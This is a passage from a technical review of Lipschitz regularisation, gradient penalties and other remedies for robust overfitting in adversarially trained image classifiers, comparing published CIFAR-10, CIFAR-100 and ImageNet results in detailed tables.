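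This correction assumes that the stronger attack would harm the early-stopped network as much as the fully trained one, which nobody has checked here. Rice and colleagues also used smaller batches, a weight decay of $5\times10^{-4}$ and a later first cut in the learning rate. The timing of the cut probably made little difference, since moving it from epoch 100 to epoch 60 on a ResNet-18 raised their best robust error only from 46.7% to 47.4%. They also chose the best checkpoint on the test set, which improved their result slightly.

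The comparison is therefore inexact, but it suggests that early stopping would probably have achieved at least as much against PGD as the penalty did, without the loss of ordinary accuracy. It does not extend to the larger gains under the Carlini–Wagner attack, because Rice and colleagues tested Euclidean perturbations only on networks trained with them. It also does not show whether the penalty would improve a network that already has early stopping. Testing that would require comparing the best checkpoints of penalised and unpenalised networks under the same attack.

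### Penalising the gradient of the loss

Finlay and colleagues penalised the slope of the loss at the training images instead of the layers' norms, partly because the product of the norms is a poor measure of the actual slope. For their networks, the product lay between $10^{12}$ and $10^{23}$, while the model's measured slope was at most 14 at every test image. The true Lipschitz constant may be higher, since the model can be steeper elsewhere.

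Their method is closely related to single-step adversarial training, which carries the implicit slope penalty that Li and Spratling described. For a small perturbation limit $\epsilon$, the most harmful step raises the loss to approximately

$$\ell(x)+\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x\ell(x)\|_*.$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the Euclidean length of the gradient for a Euclidean limit, and the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries for a per-pixel limit. With a gradient of $(3,-4)$ and a limit of 0.1, the loss rises by 0.5 in the Euclidean case and by 0.7 in the per-pixel case.

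Finlay and colleagues added a second penalty, on the steepest slope in each batch, as a stand-in for the Lipschitz constant:

$$\text{average loss}+\epsilon\,\big(\text{average slope}\big)+\lambda\,\big(\text{steepest slope}\big).$$

They estimated each slope by moving the image 0.001 in the attack direction and dividing the change in loss by that distance. This avoids the extra pass through the network needed to calculate the penalty's gradient exactly.

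The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNeXt, a residual network with parallel branches. Errors are percentages of test images, and the last two columns describe the loss gradient at those images.

| Training | Error, unaltered | Error, Euclidean 0.1 | Error, per-pixel 8/255 | Steepest slope | Average slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.07 | 53.98 | 100 | 85.21 | 1.90 |
| Single-step adversarial training | 3.87 | 23.26 | 92.74 | 35.77 | 1.10 |
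| $\epsilon=0.01$, $\lambda=0$ | 3.58 | 13.54 | 98.34 | 32.13 | 0.59 |
| $\epsilon=0.01$, $\lambda=0.1$ | 4.13 | 12.52 | 98.10 | 4.10 | 0.55 |
| $\epsilon=0.1$, $\lambda=0.1$ | 5.37 | 10.31 | 91.6 | 31.96 | 1.19 |
| $\epsilon=0.1$, $\lambda=1$ | 5.98 | 10.95 | 93.7 | 18.53 | 1.02 |

The two rows with $\epsilon=0.01$ isolate the effect of the Lipschitz penalty. It cut the steepest slope almost eightfold but lowered the error under the small Euclidean attack by only one point. Most of the improvement over the undefended network came from the penalty on the average slope. On CIFAR-100, the Lipschitz penalty lowered the error under the same attack more, from 53.8% to 46.8%, but the average slope also fell by about a quarter.

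A low average slope isn't a reliable sign of robustness either. With $\lambda=0.1$ in both cases, the network with $\epsilon=0.1$ had twice the average slope of the one with $\epsilon=0.01$. Yet the median distance needed to change a prediction was 0.48 for the network with the higher slope and 0.31 for the other.

At the usual limit of 8/255, the penalised networks misclassified at least 91.6% of the images, compared with the 54.2% that Finlay and colleagues cite for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The penalty weights explain much of the difference. A weight of $\epsilon=0.1$ imitates training on perturbations with a Euclidean length of 0.1, whereas a perturbation of 8/255 per pixel can be 17 times as long. At that length, the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to the loss at the perturbed one.

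Their networks seem to do much better than Mądry's under a Euclidean attack with a limit of 100/255, or about 0.39. The network with $\epsilon=\lambda=0.1$ misclassified 37.2% of the images, and Finlay and colleagues put the error of Mądry's network at roughly 90%. The true advantage is probably much smaller, because the 90% figure is hard to reconcile with the results of Araujo and colleagues, whose adversarially trained network without a penalty misclassified 52.3% of images at the larger limit of 0.6.

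Li and Spratling ran a more direct test by adding the slope penalty to adversarial training with ten-step PGD. The best robust accuracy stayed at 46.5%, but accuracy fell less from that peak later in training.

### Spectral penalties in vision transformers

Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *SpecFormer*, tested a spectral penalty on vision transformers, whose tokens are patches of an image. The penalty covers three weight matrices in each attention head: the query and key matrices, which the head uses to compare tokens, and the value matrix, which determines what each token contributes. It adds up their squared spectral norms over all heads and layers:

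$$\lambda\sum_{\text{layers, heads}}\Big(\|W^Q\|_2^2+\|W^K\|_2^2+\|W^V\|_2^2\Big).$$

Standard attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant, so Hu and colleagues bound its local constant instead. For $N$ tokens, an input of Frobenius norm at most $B$ and perturbations of length up to $\delta_0$, the bound is

$$N(N+1)(B+\delta_0)^2\,\|W^V\|_2\,\big(\|W^Q\|_2\|W^K\|_2+1\big).$$

Smaller spectral norms tighten this bound, but it stays very large. A typical vision transformer has 197 tokens, so the bound is about 78,000 times $(B+\delta_0)^2$ even if all three norms equal 1. The penalty also leaves out the feed-forward layers between the attention layers, so it does not control the whole network's Lipschitz constant.

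Hu and colleagues started from networks pre-trained on ImageNet and trained them adversarially for 40 epochs with a per-pixel limit of 8/255. The table gives their results for the three larger networks. Each cell shows test accuracy on unaltered images and under AutoAttack, first without the penalty and then with it. Imagenette is a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Imagenette |
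|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 82.7 / 48.3 → 87.2 / 48.8 | 61.2 / 26.1 → 54.9 / 22.8 | 91.4 / 64.4 → 89.8 / 62.0 |
| DeiT-S | 81.4 / 47.3 → 83.6 / 48.0 | 58.7 / 25.1 → 61.8 / 25.5 | 91.4 / 65.6 → 93.4 / 65.8 |
| ConViT-S | 63.8 / 35.2 → 67.7 / 36.9 | 29.0 / 12.3 → 33.0 / 14.2 | 89.2 / 60.2 → 92.4 / 65.4 |

Robust accuracy rose in seven of the nine cases, and the average change over all nine was a gain of half a point. Apart from the drop for ViT-B on CIFAR-100, the largest changes in either direction were on Imagenette. Nearly all the Imagenette accuracies are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests a test set of 500 images. Each figure would then have a sampling error of about 2 points, enough to account for most of these changes.

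In all nine cases, accuracy on unaltered images moved in the same direction as robust accuracy, usually by more. The share of correct predictions that stayed correct under attack fell in seven of them, for example from 58% to 56% for ViT-B on CIFAR-10. Araujo and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR, where the penalty lowered accuracy on unaltered images but made the remaining correct predictions more stable. In the transformers, the penalty seems to have helped the networks learn the task rather than made them less sensitive to perturbations. ConViT-S, which improved on every dataset, was the least accurate network without the penalty.

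The results for four smaller transformers are harder to trust. Accuracy should be lower under AutoAttack than under plain PGD, but it is higher in 11 of the 24 results for small networks with standard attention, with or without the penalty. For example, the unpenalised ViT-S has a CIFAR-10 accuracy of 35.5% under twenty-step PGD but 46.3% under AutoAttack. The two attacks must have differed in some other way, such as the perturbation limit or the images tested.

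On the full ImageNet dataset, the penalty raised a ViT-B's accuracy on unaltered images from 60.8% to 62.3%, but its accuracy under 100-step PGD rose only from 32.4% to 32.6%. Sampling error on 50,000 test images is about 0.2 points, so the gain under PGD could be due to chance.

Designs that change the attention mechanism itself did worse. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, a ViT-B that compares tokens by distance reached 39.8% accuracy and one based on LipsFormer reached 21.6%, compared with 48.3% for standard attention. Hu and colleagues suggest that these designs restrict the network too much, but training may also have failed in some cases. Two ConViT networks with distance-based attention scored exactly 10% on Imagenette with or without an attack, the accuracy expected from guessing among ten classes.

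Hu and colleagues also applied the penalty without adversarial training, and the gain in accuracy depended heavily on the attack used. For ViT-B on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 31.9% to 52.9% under a two-step PGD attack with a perturbation limit of 2/255, but only from 9.1% to 10.4% under AutoAttack.

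## Evidence against limiting layer norms

Liang and Huang (2020), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, found that shrinking the layer norms of convolutional networks usually improved ordinary accuracy but could slightly reduce robustness. They also found that adversarially trained networks had layer norms as large as those of ordinary networks, or larger. They concluded that small norms may be neither necessary nor effective for robustness. But they did not adversarially train any of the networks whose norms they reduced, so these results are only indirect evidence about combining norm limits with adversarial training.

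### Smaller norms without adversarial training

Liang and Huang trained four networks on CIFAR-10 and reduced their norms in three ways: weight decay, singular value clipping, and what they call norm decay. Singular value clipping lowers every singular value above a limit to that limit. Norm decay adds the average of the layers' $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$ norms to the loss.

The $\ell_\infty$ norm of a layer is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of its matrix, and the $\ell_1$ norm is the largest such sum in any column. Both are quick to compute for a convolution. The 3 by 3 averaging filter, for example, has an $\ell_\infty$ norm of nine times 1/9, or 1. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the layer's Lipschitz constant in the maximum norm, so it suits an attack with a per-pixel limit better than the spectral norm.

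The table shows a strong and a mild setting of each method. Each cell gives percentage test accuracy, first on unaltered images and then under AutoAttack.

| Regularisation | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 | SENet-18 | RegNetX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 / 60.2 | 93.2 / 37.0 | 93.1 / 35.7 | 91.8 / 34.8 |
| Weight decay, $10^{-2}$ | 91.6 / 56.3 | 94.3 / 28.2 | 94.2 / 23.5 | 93.6 / 23.7 |
| Weight decay, $10^{-4}$ | 90.1 / 60.6 | 93.1 / 33.9 | 93.0 / 37.0 | 92.3 / 30.0 |
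| Clipping to 0.5 | 87.6 / 48.8 | 93.6 / 35.2 | 93.8 / 30.5 | 93.9 / 27.7 |
| Clipping to 2.0 | 89.9 / 56.7 | 93.8 / 39.8 | 94.2 / 37.4 | 92.4 / 28.8 |
| $\ell_1$ norm decay, $10^{-2}$ | 88.1 / 56.5 | 92.5 / 24.5 | 92.3 / 33.6 | 93.7 / 29.2 |
| $\ell_1$ norm decay, $10^{-4}$ | 90.6 / 61.1 | 93.5 / 38.3 | 93.3 / 38.2 | 91.6 / 28.1 |
| $\ell_\infty$ norm decay, $10^{-2}$ | 91.8 / 56.9 | 93.0 / 20.0 | 93.0 / 28.6 | 93.4 / 23.2 |
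| $\ell_\infty$ norm decay, $10^{-4}$ | 90.8 / 60.8 | 93.1 / 38.9 | 92.8 / 37.6 | 91.8 / 27.9 |

The attack could change each pixel value by only 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit. At 4/255 and 8/255, the regularised networks had almost no robust accuracy, as one would expect after ordinary training. Liang and Huang describe adversarial training only for a separate experiment. The table therefore shows that smaller norms are a poor substitute for adversarial training, but not whether they help when combined with it. Farnia and colleagues and Araujo and colleagues tested that combination and reported gains.

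At the strong settings, robust accuracy fell in all 16 combinations of network and method, by between 1.8 and 17.0 points. Milder settings gave mixed results. Across the 64 settings in the main experiment, robust accuracy rose in 22 and fell in 42, while ordinary accuracy rose in 43.

Robustness did not fall steadily as regularisation became stronger, either. In additional runs, clipping to 0.1 gave the ResNet its highest robust accuracy, 44.1%. With $\ell_1$ norm decay at $10^{-1}$, the SENet's robust accuracy rose to 42.3%, although its ordinary accuracy fell to 78.0%. Each setting has only one reported figure, so it is hard to tell which of the smaller differences would appear again if the runs were repeated.

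Liang and Huang suggest that a constrained network may have to become steeper around the images to keep its ordinary accuracy. This is plausible for ordinary training, where the loss does not directly penalise this steepness. Adversarial training does, so the same trade-off need not occur there.

### Batch normalisation

The regularisation may not have reduced the networks' Lipschitz constants as much as intended. In some runs, the norms of the batch normalisation layers exploded while those of the other layers shrank. Liang and Huang therefore repeated the norm decay runs with the batch normalisation norms held at 5. At norm decay strengths of $10^{-3}$ and below, robust accuracy rose in all six VGG runs, by up to 4.7 points, and in three of the six ResNet runs. It fell in every SENet and RegNet run.

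This control is more convincing than the main experiment, but a norm of 5 is still a loose limit, because ten layers at that limit could together amplify a change almost ten million times.

In networks with normalisation, limiting the weights alone can still leave the Lipschitz constant very large. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* that the constant can grow exponentially with depth even if every weight matrix is orthogonal and the activations are linear. If two features are almost equal for every image in a batch, a layer that subtracts one from the other outputs values close to zero, and batch normalisation then enlarges these differences to the usual scale. The proof assumes that normalisation uses the statistics of the current batch, as it does during training but not at test time.

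*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports a more favourable result for clipping. Clipping the convolutions during training improved both test accuracy and robustness to the PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks. Clipping them to smaller values raised the norms of the batch normalisation layers, so the experiments also included a version of the network without those layers.

### Layer norms after adversarial training

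In a separate experiment, Liang and Huang trained the same four architectures with plain adversarial training, TRADES and ALP, and compared the $\ell_\infty$ norms of their layers with those of ordinarily trained networks. The adversarially trained networks had comparable or larger norms, and the difference was especially large for the ResNet and the SENet. A network can therefore be much more robust than another without having smaller layer norms.

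Training procedures may explain part of the difference, because the adversarial runs began with a learning rate of 0.1, while the first experiment used 0.01. The comparison also omits the margins, which are needed to interpret layer norms.

Even if adversarial training raises the norms, that is not an argument against limiting them. Large norms might accompany high robustness on the training images and still make that robustness carry over less well to new ones. Xiao, Sun and Luo found the same rise in their measure of spectral complexity and treated it as a possible cause of the robust generalisation gap.

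### From layer norms to changed predictions

The usual argument for limiting layer norms is that large norms give the network a large global Lipschitz constant, and therefore a large local constant around the images. The scores then change so quickly that a small perturbation can change the prediction. Liang and Huang show that large layer norms do not always produce a large global constant, and that a large global constant does not always produce a large local one.

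For the first link, they use a ReLU network with diagonal weight matrices. A small version has the layers

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1000&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1000\end{pmatrix}.$$

For the input $(3,5)$, the first layer outputs $(3000,0)$. The ReLU leaves this unchanged, and the second layer multiplies the 3000 by zero and the zero by 1000. The output is $(0,0)$, as it is for every other input, so the network's Lipschitz constant is zero even though each layer has a norm of 1000 and the product of the norms is a million.

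This network is useless as a classifier, but adding a third coordinate with a weight of 1 in both layers makes it output $\max(0,x_3)$. Its Lipschitz constant is then 1, while the product of the norms is still a million. The example shows how loose the product bound can be, but not how often training produces such cancellation.

For the second link, Liang and Huang prove that a network can be fully robust and still have an arbitrarily large global Lipschitz constant. They assume that inputs from different classes are always more than $2\epsilon$ apart, where $\epsilon$ is the perturbation limit.

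The first part shows that a fully robust network exists:

1. Surround every possible input with all the points within $\epsilon$ of it. Because the classes are more than $2\epsilon$ apart, the regions for different classes don't touch.
2. Define a function that equals 1 throughout the region for class 1, 2 throughout the region for class 2, and so on. This function is continuous on the regions.
3. By the universal approximation theorem, some neural network stays within 0.1 of this function on all the regions. Rounding its output to the nearest whole number gives the correct class under every allowed perturbation.

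The second part makes the network steep where no attack can reach. If all the regions lie between 0 and 1 in every coordinate, we can add two boxes outside this range, one with coordinates from 2 to 3 and the other from $u$ to 4, where $u$ is slightly above 3. We set the target to −1.1 on the first box and 0.1 on the second. A network within 0.1 of these targets must rise by at least 1 between the boxes. With a single input coordinate and $u=3.001$, its average slope across the gap is at least 1,000. Moving $u$ closer to 3 makes the Lipschitz constant as large as we like without affecting robustness.

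A network can therefore be robust without a small global Lipschitz constant. The proof does not show that a large constant helps or that lowering it does harm. It also does not show that training can find the robust network, since the construction uses all possible inputs and their labels.

The separation assumption is realistic for standard datasets. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from each CIFAR-10 test image to the nearest training image of another class and found a minimum of 0.220 in the maximum norm, about seven times the usual perturbation limit of 0.031. They also proved that if classes are at least $2r$ apart, a function with a local Lipschitz constant of $1/r$ around the data can classify every input correctly under perturbations smaller than $r$.

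### An orthogonal network under AutoAttack

Liang and Huang also tested a network whose layers all have a spectral norm of 1. Li, Haque and colleagues built it from orthogonal convolutions and sorting activations in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019). Under AutoAttack with a per-pixel limit of 8/255, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 8.4%, compared with 59.5% for the best published result at the time.

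Li and colleagues designed the network to resist a different attack, with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 36/255, or 0.14. A per-pixel limit of 8/255 allows a length of up to 1.74, about 12 times as much. They trained it for a margin of 0.7071, which guarantees robustness only up to a Euclidean length of $0.7071/\sqrt2=0.5$.

The network did much better against the attack it was designed for. It classified 72.2% of unaltered test images correctly and 64.1% under PGD, and its margins guaranteed correct answers on 58.3%. It had no adversarial training, unlike the networks behind the best published results. Its 8.4% accuracy under the per-pixel attack is low, but slightly better than that of the networks Liang and Huang regularised, which were almost never correct at the same limit. The test shows that a Lipschitz limit designed for small Euclidean perturbations doesn't replace adversarial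 training against larger per-pixel ones.

### What a cap on the product prevents

Capping the product of layer norms limits how often a ReLU network can change direction, as well as how steep it can be. Huster and colleagues proved this for layer norms measured in the maximum norm. Along any line through the input space, the sizes of all the changes in the network's slope, plus the absolute values of its slopes at the two ends, sum to at most $2k$, where $k$ is the product of the layer norms. Distance along the line is scaled so that one unit changes no coordinate by more than 1.

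For the absolute value function the total is 4, so its product must be at least 2. A zigzag with slopes of ±1 and nine turns has a total of $9\times2+2=20$, so its product must be at least 10 even though its Lipschitz constant is 1. Capping the product at 1 would limit the zigzag's slopes to ±0.1 and shrink its margins tenfold. A cap can therefore reduce margins most where the classes alternate often.

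Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, proved a related limit for spectral norms. If every layer has a spectral norm of at most 1, a ReLU network with a single output can have a slope of exactly 1 almost everywhere only if it is linear. Whenever a ReLU that affects the output switches off, it reduces the slope, and the other layers cannot compensate.

Both limits apply to plain chains of layers with ReLUs. Anil and colleagues showed that networks with sorting activations can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 if the layers' norms are measured suitably. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves a similar result for a class of ReLU networks with residual connections. The loss of expressive power therefore depends on the architecture as well as the Lipschitz constant.

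Huster and colleagues tested the restriction by penalising the product of the norms in small networks trained on MNIST. Weak penalties increased the perturbation size at which they could guarantee robustness, but stronger ones reduced ordinary accuracy and eventually stopped improving the guarantees. Extra layers helped little, and the guarantees were similar on training and validation images. They concluded that such networks suffer much more from underfitting than from overfitting. If the same happens in adversarial training, a strong limit would narrow the robust generalisation gap mainly by lowering accuracy on the training set.

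### Local Lipschitz constants and dropout

Since robustness depends on how the network behaves near the data, Yang and colleagues estimated local Lipschitz constants directly. For each of $n$ test images, they searched within the perturbation limit for the point $x_i'$ with the largest ratio of output change to input change. They then averaged these ratios:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\frac{\|f(x_i)-f(x_i')\|_1}{\|x_i-x_i'\|_\infty}.$$

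They used a ten-step search similar to PGD, which can miss the largest ratio, so the result may be too low. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results under a ten-step PGD attack with a limit of 0.031 (about 8/255). Accuracies are percentages and gaps are percentage points. Robust self-training here minimises a weighted sum of the losses on unaltered and perturbed images. The weight in TRADES sets how strongly the method penalises changes in the prediction.

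| Training | Accuracy, unaltered | Robust accuracy | Robust gap | Local Lipschitz estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 425.7 |
| Gradient penalty | 80.7 | 21.3 | 3.9 | 28.5 |
| Local linearity penalty | 91.4 | 22.1 | 4.5 | 94.7 |
| Plain adversarial training | 83.5 | 43.5 | 49.9 | 26.2 |
| Robust self-training, weight 2 | 83.9 | 41.8 | 43.5 | 23.8 |
| TRADES, weight 1 | 85.0 | 43.7 | 44.6 | 28.0 |
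| TRADES, weight 6 | 84.5 | 48.6 | 42.7 | 13.1 |

The most robust methods had low local Lipschitz constants but large generalisation gaps. Yang and colleagues inferred that enforcing local smoothness with these methods appears to hurt generalisation. The gaps are weak evidence for this, because the less robust networks failed on most attacked images even in the training set, which limited how large their gaps could be.

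A low local Lipschitz constant does not guarantee robustness either. The gradient penalty and plain adversarial training gave similar estimates of the constant, 28.5 and 26.2, but adversarial training had twice the robust accuracy. Differences in the margins, which the estimate does not include, may explain part of this gap.

Yang and colleagues then added dropout. The next table shows each result without it and then with it.

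| Dataset and training | Robust accuracy | Robust gap | Local Lipschitz estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training | 43.5 → 43.1 | 49.9 → 44.1 | 26.2 → 31.6 |
| CIFAR-10, robust self-training | 41.8 → 40.2 | 43.5 → 33.1 | 23.8 → 34.5 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES, weight 3 | 46.6 → 49.0 | 47.7 → 35.0 | 22.4 → 14.7 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES, weight 6 | 48.6 → 52.3 | 42.7 → 26.5 | 13.1 → 8.1 |
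| SVHN, plain adversarial training | 54.2 → 57.9 | 25.7 → 6.5 | 16.5 → 11.7 |
| SVHN, robust self-training | 51.4 → 55.2 | 36.0 → 11.3 | 23.2 → 17.6 |
| SVHN, TRADES, weight 3 | 54.4 → 62.4 | 33.3 → 7.9 | 10.2 → 5.0 |
| SVHN, TRADES, weight 6 | 58.1 → 63.2 | 23.9 → 6.0 | 5.2 → 3.3 |

The generalisation gap narrowed in all eight cases, but robust accuracy rose in only six. The local Lipschitz estimate fell in those six and rose in the other two. For plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the gap shrank by 5.9 points only because robust training accuracy fell by 6.3 points.

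Within each training method, robust accuracy on new images was higher when the local Lipschitz constant was lower, but the generalisation gap did not track the constant. This gives some support to the idea behind Lipschitz regularisation, though not to limiting layer norms in particular. Dropout might have improved robustness in some other way and lowered the local constant as a side effect.

### Sufficient without being necessary

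A Lipschitz limit can still be a useful way to make networks robust, even though some networks are robust without one. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) proved in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* that a global Lipschitz constant can in principle guarantee as much robustness as local ones. If a classifier's local constants guarantee robustness on a finite set of points, another classifier exists whose global constant guarantees robustness on the same points.

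Their construction makes the score grow in proportion to the distance from the boundary between the classes. Suppose two points with different labels lie at 0 and 1, and the perturbation limit is 0.4. The function $x-0.5$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a score of size 0.5 at both points, so no perturbation shorter than 0.5 changes either prediction. Leino and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find such functions easily and that the computed bound may be too loose, but they trained a network on MNIST with a guaranteed accuracy of 63% for Euclidean perturbations up to 1.58.

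A limit on the Lipschitz constant alone also excludes fewer classifiers than it might seem. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that rescaling a network's scores to give it a constant of 1 leaves its predictions and robustness unchanged. Liang and Huang had argued that a strict limit can reduce accuracy because no function with a constant of 1 fits $1/x$ well between 0.5 and 1. But a classifier that only has to decide whether $1/x$ exceeds 1.5 can use the sign of $2/3-x$, a function with a constant of 1.

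Whether a limit prevents overfitting therefore depends on the loss. Béthune and colleagues trained a network with a constant of 1 to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, so the limit by itself did not prevent memorisation. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, they studied the loss

$$\ln\big(1+e^{-\tau y f(x)}\big),$$

where $\tau$ is called the temperature. Multiplying $\tau$ by ten has the same effect as allowing a Lipschitz constant ten times as large.

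When the Lipschitz limit is tight and the temperature $\tau$ is low, fitting a wrong label reduces the loss only slightly. For example, two images with opposite labels, one of them wrong, might be 0.5 apart. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, their scores can differ by at most 0.5, as with 0.25 and −0.25. Fitting both labels with these scores lowers the loss per image from 0.69, its value at a score of zero, to 0.58 at $\tau=1$ and almost to zero at $\tau=100$.

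Adversarial training makes the same limit more restrictive. If an attack can move each image by 0.1, it can bring the two images to within 0.3 of each other, so the scores of the attacked images can differ by at most 0.3. At $\tau=1$, fitting both labels under attack then lowers the loss only to 0.62. A Lipschitz limit could therefore control capacity during adversarial training, even if robustness itself doesn't require small norms. The limit restricts correctly labelled images in the same way.

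## Comparison with other remedies for robust overfitting

Early stopping is the simplest remedy for robust overfitting, and most alternatives barely improve on it. Rice and colleagues compared it with five others by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each, using a ten-step PGD attack and a per-pixel limit of 8/255. Only extra training images clearly improved on early stopping. They did not test any Lipschitz method, so their results provide a baseline for such methods but don't show whether one can beat it.

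### Early stopping and standard regularisers

The $\ell_1$ penalty adds the absolute values of the weights to the loss, and the $\ell_2$ penalty, or weight decay, adds their squares. Cutout blanks out a random square of each image. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. Rice and colleagues also filled half of each batch with extra data from a set of half a million photographs that an ordinary classifier had labelled.

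The table gives test errors in per cent. As before, "best" is the lowest robust error at any checkpoint and "final" is the average error over the last five epochs. For early stopping, "final" is instead the error at the checkpoint chosen using 1,000 held-back training images.

| Remedy | Robust error, final | Robust error, best | Error on unaltered images, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 46.9 | 46.7 | 18.2 |
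| $\ell_1$ penalty | 53.0 | 48.6 | 15.9 |
| $\ell_2$ penalty | 55.2 | 46.4 | 15.7 |
| Cutout | 48.8 | 46.7 | 16.8 |
| Mixup | 49.1 | 46.3 | 23.3 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 47.1 | 40.2 | 23.0 |

An appendix to the paper gives the final error with the $\ell_2$ penalty as 51.4% instead of 55.2%. Early stopping gives a lower error than either figure.

At their best checkpoints, the $\ell_2$ penalty, cutout and mixup were within 0.4 points of plain adversarial training. A small change to the learning rate had a larger effect, as using 0.006 instead of 0.01 after the first cut lowered the best error from 46.7% to 46.0%. These regularisers therefore did little except reduce the later rise in error, which early stopping avoids anyway.

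Of the remedies Rice and colleagues tested, the two weight penalties are the most similar to a Lipschitz limit, because smaller weights also mean smaller layer norms. At high strengths, they removed the generalisation gap completely but made robust test error worse. The penalties did not cover the batch normalisation layers, which could partly undo the reduction in norms, so a Lipschitz limit that covers those layers might behave differently. On a small AlexNet, Farnia and colleagues found that spectral normalisation outperformed weight decay and dropout, but they did not compare it with early stopping.

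The extra photographs lowered the best robust test error from 46.7% to 40.2%. Rice and colleagues picked both checkpoints on the test images, so the two figures are comparable. The gain still depended on early stopping, because robust test error varied across a range of almost 10 points from epoch to epoch, even after the training error had settled.

### Smoothing predictions and weights

Tianlong Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting May Be Mitigated by Properly Learned Smoothening*, combined softened labels with stochastic weight averaging. To soften the labels, they trained the network partly on the predictions of previously trained networks, which spread some probability over the wrong classes. Stochastic weight averaging keeps a running average of the weights from successive epochs and uses it as the final network.

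Across several datasets, attacks and training methods, the combination raised accuracy on unaltered images by 3.7 to 6.7 points but robust accuracy by only 0.2 to 2.0 points. The softer labels address the same cause of robust overfitting as the temporal ensembling of Dong, Xu and colleagues.

### Adversarial weight perturbation

Averaged weights tend to lie in a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the weights hardly raise it. Dongxian Wu, Shu-Tao Xia and Yisen Wang (2020) aimed for such regions directly in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*. Their method attacks the weights as well as the images:

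$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\nu_l\|\le\gamma\|\theta_l\|}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f_{\theta+\nu}(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

Here $\nu_l$ is the change to the weights $\theta_l$ of layer $l$, and $\gamma$ limits its size relative to those weights, typically to 0.5%. For each batch, the method first runs PGD on the images, then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss. It computes the gradient at the shifted weights but applies the update to the original ones.

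Without weight perturbation, the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under PGD fell from 52.8% at the best checkpoint to 44.4% at the last. With weight perturbation, it fell only from 55.4% to 54.7%, so almost all of the robust overfitting was removed. Weight perturbation also improved accuracy at the best checkpoint by 2.6 points, which early stopping cannot do.

The gain from weight perturbation seems to shrink when there is more data. *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, reproduces part of an older ranking of robust CIFAR-10 networks. In that ranking, weight perturbation with extra data reached 60.0% robust accuracy, compared with 59.5% for an earlier method that used unlabelled images on the same architecture. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 1.4 points lower than the earlier method's.

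David Stutz, Matthias Hein and Bernt Schiele (2021) measured flatness in many adversarially trained networks and found that flatter ones generalised better. Flatness also declined as robust overfitting set in. Their evidence is correlational, whereas Wu and colleagues changed the training objective.

Flatness in the weights does not guarantee a small Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output changes when the input changes. For example, the model $f(x)=wx$ outputs 1 both when $w=0.1$ and $x=10$ and when $w=10$ and $x=0.1$. Changing the weight by 0.5% changes the output by 0.005 in both cases, so weight perturbation has the same effect on each. But the Lipschitz constant is 0.1 in the first case and 10 in the second.

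A network's sensitivity to changes in its weights is still related to its sensitivity to changes in its inputs. In the PAC-Bayes argument, the product of the spectral norms limits how much a relative change in the weights can move the scores. Small norms with good margins therefore make a network tolerant of weight changes, but such tolerance doesn't rule out a network that is steep in its inputs.

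### Activation functions with low curvature

Another remedy changes only the activation function. Vasu Singla, Sahil Singla and colleagues (2021) found in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* that activations whose slope changes gradually gave smaller ordinary and robust generalisation gaps. The ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, while SiLU, which multiplies its input by a sigmoid, makes the same transition smoothly. Leaky ReLU also reduced the gaps. It keeps a small slope for negative inputs, so its jump is smaller than the ReLU's.

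Replacing ReLU with SiLU does not work by lowering Lipschitz constants, because SiLU's steepest slope is about 1.1, slightly more than ReLU's. It fits Li and Spratling's account, in which growing curvature weakens the PGD attack during training. But a smaller gap between training and test robustness doesn't by itself establish better robustness on new images.

### Generated images

The largest gains have come from training on images produced by diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic images. These models can supply so many images that the network rarely trains on the same one twice, so it has little opportunity to memorise them. This addresses the shortage of data that Schmidt and colleagues identified.

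Zekai Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a CIFAR-10 network with generated images, and *Auto-ART* (2026) lists its robust accuracy as 70.7%. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), Brian Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) trained on 300 million generated images and reached 74%, using more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. The scaling law that Bartoldson's group fitted levels off at about 90%, and reaching that level would take around $10^{30}$ operations, a billion times as many.

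### The best attack-tested results

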